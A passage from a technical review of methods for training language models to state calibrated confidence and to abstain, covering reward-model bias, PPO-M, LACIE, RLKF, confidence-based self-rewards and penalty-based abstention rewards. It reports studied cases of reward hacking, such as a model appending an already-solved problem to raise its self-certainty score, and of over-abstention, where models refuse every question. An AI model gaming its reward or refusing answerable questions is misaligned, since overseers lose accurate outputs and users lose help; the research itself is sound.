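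To find a cause, they tested the reward models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They added a random confidence score to each answer and included instructions for reading the scale. When they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was a preferred or a rejected one. When the rejected answer had the high score and the preferred answer the low one, the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often than they did without any scores.

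A similar bias affects abstention. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, trained a reward model on ordinary helpfulness data and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward model correctly preferred an answer to a refusal on 95% of the problems that the language model could solve, but preferred the refusal on only 27% of those it couldn't. Training a language model using PPO with such a reward model would encourage it to guess.

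The bias may come from the people who label the data. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) cites earlier work that found models trained on human feedback to be worse calibrated than base models, and attributed this to preference data that penalise hedging. An annotator who doesn't know the answer must judge mainly by how convincing each response sounds.

### Does preference training make calibration worse?

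The results from Leng and colleagues are more mixed than their summary, in which they state that ordinary PPO raises ECE and lowers AUROC. In their results for Llama3-8B, across six datasets and two ways of prompting, ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, and AUROC rose in six and fell in six.

Much of the fall in ECE comes from better accuracy rather than lower confidence. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised accuracy from 54.8% to 73.9%, and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%.

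The ordinary PPO run had no prompts asking for confidence, so the reward model's preference for high confidence scores could affect the model only indirectly. Leng and colleagues also ran a version in which a quarter of the single-turn prompts requested a confidence score. ECE was then higher than before PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons. In three of them AUROC was 0.500, as if the model had stated the same confidence every time. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a biased reward model can damage calibration, and it means that asking for confidence during training can do harm if the reward model simply prefers high scores.

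These experiments used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The DPO stage of Tülu 3 generally increased abstention, so preference training does not always reduce it. The effect probably depends on whether the preference data favour responses that admit doubt.

### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M retrains the reward model before the RL stage. It makes four versions of each pair, with a high and a low confidence score on both the preferred and the rejected answer, and minimises

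−log σ(R(preferred, high) − R(preferred, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

where R is the reward model's score. The reward model learns to favour high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward r for the answer alone, and compares r with a running average of recent rewards:

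adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

High stated confidence raises the adjusted reward for answers that score above average and lowers it for answers that score below. For example, if the average reward is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 has an adjusted reward of 1.9 when the stated confidence is 0.9, and 1.1 when it is 0.1. For an answer that scores 0.5, the same two confidences give 0.1 and 0.9.

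The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without written reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
| PPO, with prompts asking for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

PPO-C had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all twelve Llama comparisons, and its conversation quality changed little. AUROC rose in seven comparisons, fell in five, and never exceeded 0.65. The corrections mostly taught the model to state lower confidence. They did little to make its confidence separate right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for abstention.

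The design of the rewards helps explain this. Both methods treat a preferred or high-scoring answer as correct, although a reward model may score a fluent error highly. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated confidence c, so the reward is always highest at an extreme. If the answer's expected reward is above average, stating 100% earns more than stating 70%, even when the true p is 0.7. PPO-M likewise teaches only a contrast between high and low confidence, so neither method gives the highest reward for a stated confidence equal to p.

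Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M comparisons to the DPO loss, and used the resulting method, CDPO, on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with DPO. On GSM8K with written reasoning, the model's AUROC rose from 0.525 to 0.718 and its ECE fell from 0.418 to 0.189. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data reached only 0.595 and 0.346, so most of the improvement came from the comparisons between confidence scores. The improvements were smaller on the other datasets, and on an easy science test ordinary DPO had the lower ECE.

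### Preference pairs that teach doubt

A developer can also build the preference data around expressed confidence from the start. The method in *LACIE* uses two copies of a language model, a speaker and a listener. The speaker writes ten responses to each trivia question, each with some indication of confidence. A program removes the answer from each response, so the listener has to judge whether to accept the answer from how confident the remaining text sounds.

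An answer key shows which responses are right, and the method ranks them in this order:

- right and accepted, or wrong and rejected (equally good)
- right and rejected
- wrong and accepted

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues turned 10,000 questions into about 14,000 preference pairs and trained several models on them with DPO. For the Mistral-7B base model, the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probabilities rose from 0.54 to 0.74. When the pairs ranked answers only by correctness, it rose only to 0.58, so most of the improvement came from taking the listener into account.

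The ranking places a wrong answer that the listener rejects above a right answer that it rejects. Among responses that sound doubtful, it therefore favours wrong answers, which could teach a model to give them whenever it hedges. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that accuracy on the questions the models still answered was generally comparable after training, so this effect was probably small. A developer copying the method might still prefer to rank the two cases equally.

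The models learned to abstain even though the training data contained no abstentions. Mistral-7B's abstention rate rose from 0.8% to 25%, and the base model had been much less accurate on the questions where the trained model abstained. Learning to express doubt about wrong answers apparently also taught the models to withhold some of them. The effect varied with the starting model, and the rate for the chat version of Llama3-70B rose only from 2% to 5%, possibly because its developers had trained it to avoid unnecessary refusals.

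Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had five annotators accept or reject Mistral-7B's answers to 100 questions, and excluded from the analysis questions whose answers the annotators already knew. The annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed (31 and 30). The sample is small, but few studies in this area test whether people make better decisions. The trained model could also be rude when it was confident. It gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale when it correctly named the month of the attack with 100% confidence.

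Xu and colleagues put refusals directly into the preference data, in a method called reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF). The model answers each question several times, and the results determine the pair:

- If every answer is right, an answer ranks above a refusal.
- If some are right and some wrong, a right answer ranks above a wrong one.
- If every answer is wrong, a refusal ranks above an answer.

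A reward model trains on these pairs after first learning from ordinary helpfulness data, and PPO then trains the language model against it.

The rules seldom produce a refusal on a question like C, because with ten samples and a p of 0.2, all ten answers are wrong only about 11% of the time. In nearly all other cases, the pair trains the model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one, which doesn't help if the model can't tell them apart. The reward model has to learn when a refusal is better mainly from questions where p is close to 0 or 1, and the rules don't set an answer threshold between those extremes.

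For questions without an answer key, RLKF ranks an answer above a refusal if more than half the samples agree, and below it if fewer than half do. This rule covers more of the uncertain questions, but it rewards errors the model repeats.

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B and compared it with the same model without a system prompt, which attempted almost every question. They used answer keys to build the arithmetic pairs and agreement alone to build the GSM8K pairs.

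| Test and model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, original | 36.1% | 59.4% | 96% | 62% |
| Arithmetic, RLKF | 31.9% | 11.9% | 44% | 27% |
| TriviaQA, original | 58.9% | 38.8% | 98% | 40% |
| TriviaQA, RLKF | 50.1% | 18.1% | 68% | 27% |
| GSM8K, original | 24.6% | 73.8% | 98% | 75% |
| GSM8K, RLKF | 17.0% | 40.4% | 57% | 70% |

On arithmetic, RLKF removed four fifths of the errors and about one in eight of the right answers. The trained model refused more often on multiplication, division and long numbers, and less often on easy sums. On GSM8K, however, it did only slightly better than abstaining at random. It lost almost a third of its right answers and was still wrong on 70% of the questions it attempted, compared with 75% under random abstention.

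Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred arithmetic responses generalised worse. That model attempted only about 20% of the GSM8K problems and got 77% of those wrong. But sampling ten answers from a model without RLKF, and abstaining when they disagreed, did better than RLKF on GSM8K, with 20.1% right and 22.9% wrong, though it used ten times as much compute per question. The comparison suggests that agreement among the model's answers carried useful information about p and that RLKF captured only part of it.

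## Using the model's own confidence as the reward

RLVR needs a reference answer for every training problem. These answers are expensive to write, and harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. In 2025, several groups instead rewarded models for their own confidence, without using reference answers. This worked surprisingly well on mathematics benchmarks, at least for a while. The method is risky for developers who want a model to abstain, because it raises confidence directly but raises accuracy only where more confident answers are already more likely to be correct.

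### Four signals

Intuitor, the method that Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, proposed, keeps GRPO but replaces the right-or-wrong reward with self-certainty. At each step of a response, the model gives every token j in its vocabulary of V tokens a probability q_j. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from uniform:

self-certainty = average over the response of −(1/V) × Σ log(V × q_j)

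RENT, from Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewards negative entropy:

reward = average over the response of Σ q_j log q_j

Agarwal and colleagues studied two similar rewards under the name EM-RL. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one adds up the negative entropies instead of averaging them, and the other is the log-probability of the sampled text. For entropy minimisation to help, the model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness.

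*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it and 0 to the rest. The method requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits numerical answers better than essays.

Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) turns a model's confidence into preference pairs. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) generate ten responses to each question, one starting with each of the ten most likely first tokens. They score each response by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the final answer. In each pair, the response with the larger average gap is preferred. They then use the pairs to train a reward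 model for PPO or to train the model directly with DPO.

A vocabulary of only four tokens shows how the three token-based scores behave.

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Negative entropy | Top-two gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 | 0.60 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 | 0.96 |

All three measures rise together. Negative entropy can't exceed 0 and the gap can't exceed 1, but self-certainty grows without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero.

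### The gains reported in 2025

Zhao and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with three different rewards, then tested it on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH500) and code (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
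| Majority agreement | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

As a reward, majority agreement did about as well as the answer key on mathematics. Self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics but better on code, which was not in the training data.

Some of the reported gains come from learning the expected format. Training with Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, mainly because the model had been answering chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. Prabhudesai and colleagues controlled for this with a reward that checked only the format. On AIME, a hard high-school competition, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 11.0% before training, 15.6% with the format reward and 27.0% with RENT. On GSM8K, where the same model started at 90.6%, the format reward did as well as RENT.

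Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared RENT with their own runs of other methods on the same model. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model scored 50.2% before training, 52.8% with random rewards, 55.5% with Intuitor, 55.9% with majority agreement and 57.7% with RENT. RENT's lead over majority agreement comes entirely from AIME, which has 30 problems. Except on GSM8K, they trained on the test questions, without the answers, so most of these results show adaptation to a known set of questions rather than general improvement. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that internal rewards helped base models early in training but did little for instruction-tuned ones.

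### How the reward entrenches errors

Ten samples on question A might include nine right answers and one wrong one. The majority is right, so the rewards are the same as with an answer key. For question C, suppose the model gives one particular wrong answer half the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 30%. A typical group of ten then has five copies of the common wrong answer and two right answers. An answer key would again give the right answers an advantage of +2.0 and the rest −0.5. Majority agreement instead gives each copy of the common wrong answer +1.0 and everything else, including the right answers, −1.0.

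More samples would not fix this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong majority: the model's most likely answer is wrong, or the sample is too small to identify it. On B, if all the wrong answers agree, the majority of three samples is wrong 35% of the time, and more samples reduce that rate. On C, the most likely answer is itself wrong, so more samples make a wrong majority more likely.

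He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect of repeated training. If a KL penalty with weight β limits each round, the best policy for that round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). With β = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Rounds | A, right answer | C, favourite wrong answer | C, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
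| 0 | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 73.1% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 95.3% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.3% |

In each round, this calculation measures the penalty from the previous round's model. A penalty measured from the original model would stop the process at the values reached after one round. But developers use weights much smaller than 1. At 0.005, the default in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a single round would multiply the odds by e^200, so the penalty offers almost no protection. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority rewards push the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

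If we include B and assume its most common answer is correct, training takes A and B to 100% and C to 0%, so average accuracy rises from 57% to 67%. It stops improving there, at the accuracy a majority vote would have had before training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that self-rewarding helps only while the majority vote is more accurate than a single answer. Once all the samples agree, the two are equally accurate.

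Training improves accuracy but makes abstention harder. Before training, agreement on the most common answer was 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C, so a developer could have set a cut-off of 0.55 and withheld the model's answer to C. After training, agreement is close to 1 on all three, so that cut-off no longer excludes C. Sharpening also happens under ordinary RLVR, but there the answers that become more likely are the ones that match the answer key. All four signals also score "I don't know" like any other response. Under majority agreement, it earns a reward only when it is the most common response, so training would push the model towards abstaining on C every time or never.

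RLSF is the only one of these methods whose developers present it as a way to improve calibration, and their results are mixed. The largest improvement was for Gemma 2 2B on the ARC Easy science questions, where the PPO version cut ECE from 0.161 to 0.051 and the DPO version raised it slightly. The model was already 97% accurate, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.03 of the original ECE. Most of the rest was underconfidence, which a reward for confidence should reduce. On GSM8K, a Qwen2.5 7B model's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 58.6%, but its ECE barely changed, from 0.429 to 0.419. At 58.6% accuracy, a model that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.414, so the trained model was about as overconfident as it could be.

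### Rise and collapse

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards work in the same way. Each can be written in terms of a cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two probability distributions, using information from the model being trained. Maximising the reward therefore concentrates probability on whatever the model favoured at the start. The main proof covers majority agreement and assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. The same argument extends to the other rewards.

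To test this, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once using majority agreement as the reward and once using an answer key. Early on, majority agreement matched or beat the answer key on three competition benchmarks. Then its reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They also tuned the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five confidence rewards, but performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. The most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

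The rewards failed in different ways:

- Self-certainty and majority agreement declined slowly and lasted through the first pass.
- The probability of the whole response favoured very short answers, because it shrinks with length.
- The two entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict.

In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues took 25 problems from MATH500 and trained on each one separately for 100 epochs, using the log-probability reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. In the other three its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

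However, the collapse also depends on the number of problems, so single-problem sharpening can't fully explain it. Every run had 600 training steps, but those with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable while those with 512 or more collapsed. The model trained on 512 problems also drifted about twice as far from its starting version as the one trained on 32. He et al. suggest that a small set lets the model memorise particular answers without changing its general behaviour.

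*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this in more detail. Some parameters affect only one problem, while others move the answers to all problems in the same direction, for example towards a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameters receive 1/N of the training signal, while the shared ones receive all of it. A larger set therefore gives a shared bias more time to grow before the individual answers settle. In the simplest version, with two possible answers and three samples per problem, a shared bias grows while the favourites have a probability below about 79%, so B would be vulnerable but A would not.

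*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports what looks like this kind of collapse. After 846 steps of majority-reward training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every problem. In one response it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, then answered 0. The response earned full reward because every other sample had the answer 0.

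Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer that compared sums of digits. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and putting the direction back made collapse return. But forecasts made before training were right no more often than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

### What predicts the turning point

He and colleagues attribute the timing of collapse mainly to how well the starting model's confidence matches correctness. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed stable throughout training, while the Qwen2.5 base model of the same size collapsed by step 200. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer. The base models started with higher entropy, so models that are less certain at the start may be at greater risk.

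The Model Collapse Step is a proposed measure for comparing models before a full RL run. It is the training step at which reward accuracy, the agreement between the model's own rewards and those from an answer key, falls below 1%. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary RLVR. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models collapsed between steps 14 and 195, and the test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs.

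The result is useful but limited. Changing the batch size and number of samples greatly shifted when the collapse occurred, although the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable, so a developer can't use the measure to predict when a particular run will collapse. He and colleagues also describe the measure as needing no answer key, which is true of the training, but computing reward accuracy as they define it requires one.

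### Replies and remedies

Zhao and colleagues argue that the confidence signal is safe if it is computed with the current model as training proceeds. When they scored responses with a frozen copy of the starting model, the model in training learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its responses. This raised its self-certainty while its accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model prevented this. A model trained that way became more confident overall, but its self-certainty still separated right from wrong answers on MATH500 better than that of a model trained with an answer key.

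This is the best evidence that a confidence reward does not have to ruin discrimination, but it comes from problems much like the training set and from runs that had not collapsed. Updating the scorer does not give it outside information about which answers are right. The five rewards that He and colleagues tested were also computed from the current model, and they still declined.

Early stopping has better support. After ten updates with Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B scored 81.1% on GSM8K, higher than both the 75.8% it reached after ten updates with an answer key and the 79.2% it scored at the end of Intuitor training. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the reward keeps rising through the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of the majority labels falls before the model's performance drops sharply, which would make a good warning sign. Measuring that accuracy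 requires some problems with known answers, but probably far fewer than RLVR needs for training. In the same experiment, training stayed stable when the wrong majority labels were masked out, which supports the account of C above.

He et al. recommend the method for small test-time datasets. Training on 40 competition problems without their answers improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME, with no collapse. When they trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was usually wrong, scores on two other benchmarks still rose.

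That last result is less reassuring for abstention, because after 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all 32 training problems and the samples increasingly agreed on it. The training was safe for other questions, but when a model is trained at test time, the training questions are the ones someone wants answered. A developer who only needs answers to a small set of questions could take the majority vote without training and keep the level of agreement as a confidence estimate.

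Other remedies make the agreement harder to obtain. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also takes the majority answer from a reworded version of the question. Its voting accuracy stayed stable on three Qwen models, while accuracy under ordinary majority training peaked early and then dropped sharply. The method can still reward a wrong answer if most of the model's responses to both versions of the question agree on it.

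*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers so that a common error doesn't win the vote. He et al. also consider external checks more promising than confidence. They trained models on a number puzzle in which it is hard to find an expression that reaches a target but easy to check one, and had each model check its own solutions. This worked much better than an entropy reward, and an instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Such checks are possible for arithmetic and code, but a fact such as a person's birthday has to be looked up.

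## Setting the reward for "I don't know"

When a developer can check answers, the most direct way to make abstention worthwhile is to penalise the model for wrong answers. The right penalty depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The answer threshold

With 1 point for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", the expected reward for answering is

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

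Setting this to 0 and solving for p gives the answer threshold, t = λ/(1 + λ). The table shows the expected reward for answering each question.

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.6) | C (p = 0.2) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Answer all three |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | Answer A and B |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −2.2 | Answer A |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.1 | −3.4 | −7.8 | Answer none |

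C. K. Chow worked out the rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Such a system should reject a case when the probability p that its best guess is right falls below a threshold, which is determined by the relative penalties for errors and rejections. The rule assumes that p is known. A language model has to learn a usable estimate of p during training, which the reward encourages but does not guarantee.

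Terven and colleagues write the same reward on a different scale, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected reward for answering is then p − t. At t = 0.75, the three rewards are 0.25, −0.75 and 0, and multiplying them by 4 gives 1, −3 and 0, the rewards for λ = 3. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so both scales produce identical advantages. Without that division, the scale can affect the size of the updates. At λ = 10, a right answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one, but on Terven and colleagues' scale the difference is always 1 point, which is convenient for training one model at several thresholds.

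A developer can also change the reward for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns r, the threshold becomes

t = (λ + r) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, raising r from 0 to 0.5 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the same as raising λ to 3 while keeping r at 0. Lowering r to −0.5 moves it to 0.25. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) interprets r as the value of whatever happens after the model abstains. If a person or a stronger model takes over the question, abstaining may be worth much more than 0.

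The penalty also changes the individual GRPO updates. In the earlier group on question C, with one right guess, three wrong guesses and one "I don't know", raising λ from 0 to 1 changes the abstention's advantage from −0.5 to +0.5 and the guesses' average advantage from +0.125 to −0.125. A group of four wrong answers and one abstention provides no signal at λ = 0, but at λ = 1 the abstention gets an advantage of +2.0 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. *KARL* (2026) reports that such groups can dominate early training and drive a model into an "abstention trap".

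### TruthRL: a penalty of 1

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, used GRPO with λ = 1 to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were only 656 of them. Wei and colleagues tested the models on CRAG and on three benchmarks not used in training: Natural Questions, which asks for single facts, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several. The models answered each benchmark once from memory and once with retrieved documents, which for CRAG meant up to 50 web pages per question. Llama-3.3-70B graded the answers against reference answers.

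The baselines included supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, RLKF, and a method based on *R-Tuning* (2023), which uses "I don't know" as the training label for questions beyond the model's knowledge. Another was a version of TruthRL with a right-or-wrong reward, which scored abstaining the same as a wrong answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieval.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
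|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Supervised, reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
| Supervised, R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 38% |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| RL, TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

The hallucination rate, which is the share of questions answered wrongly, fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. TruthRL gave 3.7 points fewer right answers than right-or-wrong RL, but also 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, which roughly halved the hallucination rate. A model that abstained at random on 24% of the questions would have lost about 14 points of right answers, so TruthRL's abstentions were well targeted.

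The trade-off was less favourable elsewhere. TruthRL was less accurate than right-or-wrong RL in all 16 combinations of model, benchmark and retrieval setting. Without retrieval, it was also less accurate than the untrained models on every benchmark, and Qwen's average accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. With retrieval, Llama's accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, while Qwen's fell on Natural Questions and MuSiQue.

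MuSiQue was the hardest case. With retrieval, Llama got 26.1% right under the right-or-wrong reward. Under TruthRL, it got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong, which at λ = 1 is slightly worse than abstaining on everything. The same was true of TruthRL for both models in both settings.

Wei and colleagues rank the methods mainly by a truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This equals the average TruthRL reward, so the ranking favours the method trained on it. Comparing the separate rates in the table is fairer.

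The choice of grader mattered as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues trained with a simple rule-based grader, the model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of the CRAG questions but gave almost no right answers. A rule that compares wording would mark "0" wrong as the answer to how many times Lizzo has won the Grammy for Album of the Year, because the reference says that she has never won it. If a grader accepts only half of all valid answers, the chance of a reward on question A falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and at λ = 1 abstaining becomes the better choice. The evaluation was less sensitive to the grader, with hallucination rates of 20.2% and 18.2% when two other large language models graded the answers.

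The improvement was smaller for a stronger model. Llama-3.3-70B's hallucination rate on CRAG fell from 26.4% to 17.3%, with accuracy almost unchanged at about 58%.

Pan and colleagues object that TruthRL's reward fixes the threshold at 0.5 however hard the questions are. They derive an abstention reward of 1 − 2p, estimating p from the attempts in each group, and use it to adjust the abstention's advantage. But at λ = 1 answering is worth 2p − 1, which exceeds 1 − 2p exactly when p is above 0.5, so the adjustment strengthens the existing incentive without moving the threshold. The gain was small, with abstention improving on 17 of 31 test sets in one training run per method. A fixed threshold is also reasonable in principle, because a harder question lowers p but does not make an error worse.

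### Varying the abstention reward

Wei and colleagues trained two more versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different rewards for abstaining. These are the results on CRAG with retrieval.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their truthfulness score also counts an abstention as 0. If the score counts an abstention as 0.5 instead, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 51.6 and the model trained with a reward of 0 scores 49.2. Raising the confidence threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.75 removed 6.1 points of right answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the withheld answers would therefore have been right, which is between the two thresholds and so consistent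 with the theory.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar sweep on two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. The questions came from medical entrance exams and had four answer choices plus an "I don't know" option. The reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

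| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining has no advantage at a threshold of 0.25, and neither model abstained there. Granite's behaviour changed abruptly between thresholds of 0.375 and 0.5, which lie on either side of its overall accuracy of about 47%. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones should give every question the same chance of being right, so its best policy switches from answering everything to answering nothing as the threshold passes its accuracy. Granite came close to that pattern. Qwen was right about 67% of the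 time when it had to answer, above all four thresholds, and its abstention rose more gradually.

Jha and colleagues recommend abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3, although Granite answered no questions at the top of that range. Qwen's results are also less encouraging when compared with the untrained model given the "I don't know" option. With a reward of 0, training reduced right answers by about 10 points and left the error rate unchanged. With a reward of 0.3, right and wrong answers each fell by 17 points. The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points, and the sweep is better evidence for the overall pattern than for any particular setting.

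On open-ended competition mathematics, the reward had no effect on Granite's abstention. The untrained model said "I don't know" on only 0.03% of the problems, so RL had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore added a warm-up before RL, fine-tuning the model on data with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After RL, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 39%. Its error rate was half that of the untrained model. The model trained without the warm-up got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the warm-up reduced right answers by 31 points and wrong answers by only 8. This may be because training on random labels teaches a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it.

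### Varying the penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied λ itself, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle has five to seven inhabitants, and the model must work out which are knights. About a third of the puzzles were hard. They trained a separate model for each of six penalties:

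- At λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong.
- At λ = 1, 2 and 5, errors fell below 2%. The models abstained on about 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones.
- At λ = 10, errors fell below 1% and the model abstained on about 40% of all puzzles.
- At λ = 20, the model abstained on everything.

Mohamadi and colleagues then scored every model under every penalty. The model trained at λ = 0 scored 0.837 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The λ = 5 model scored 0.659 and 0.547 under the same two penalties. From these figures, the λ = 5 model scores higher than the λ = 0 model once the penalty exceeds about 1.2 points per error. The best model for each penalty was usually one trained at or near that penalty, so a developer who trains with a fixed λ gets a model suited to one level of risk.

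The evidence for this specialisation is weaker at high penalties. When the penalty for an error was 20 points, the λ = 10 model scored 0.559, barely above the λ = 5 model. The λ = 20 model always abstained, so it scored 0 at every penalty, which was worse than the λ = 5 model each time.

Raising λ in the sweep increased the penalty for overlong responses as well as for wrong answers. Responses over the 4,096-token limit lost 1.5λ points, which put more pressure on the models to reason briefly. Average responses shrank from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,200 and 2,200. Some of the extra abstention may come from shorter reasoning, which could lower p on hard puzzles.

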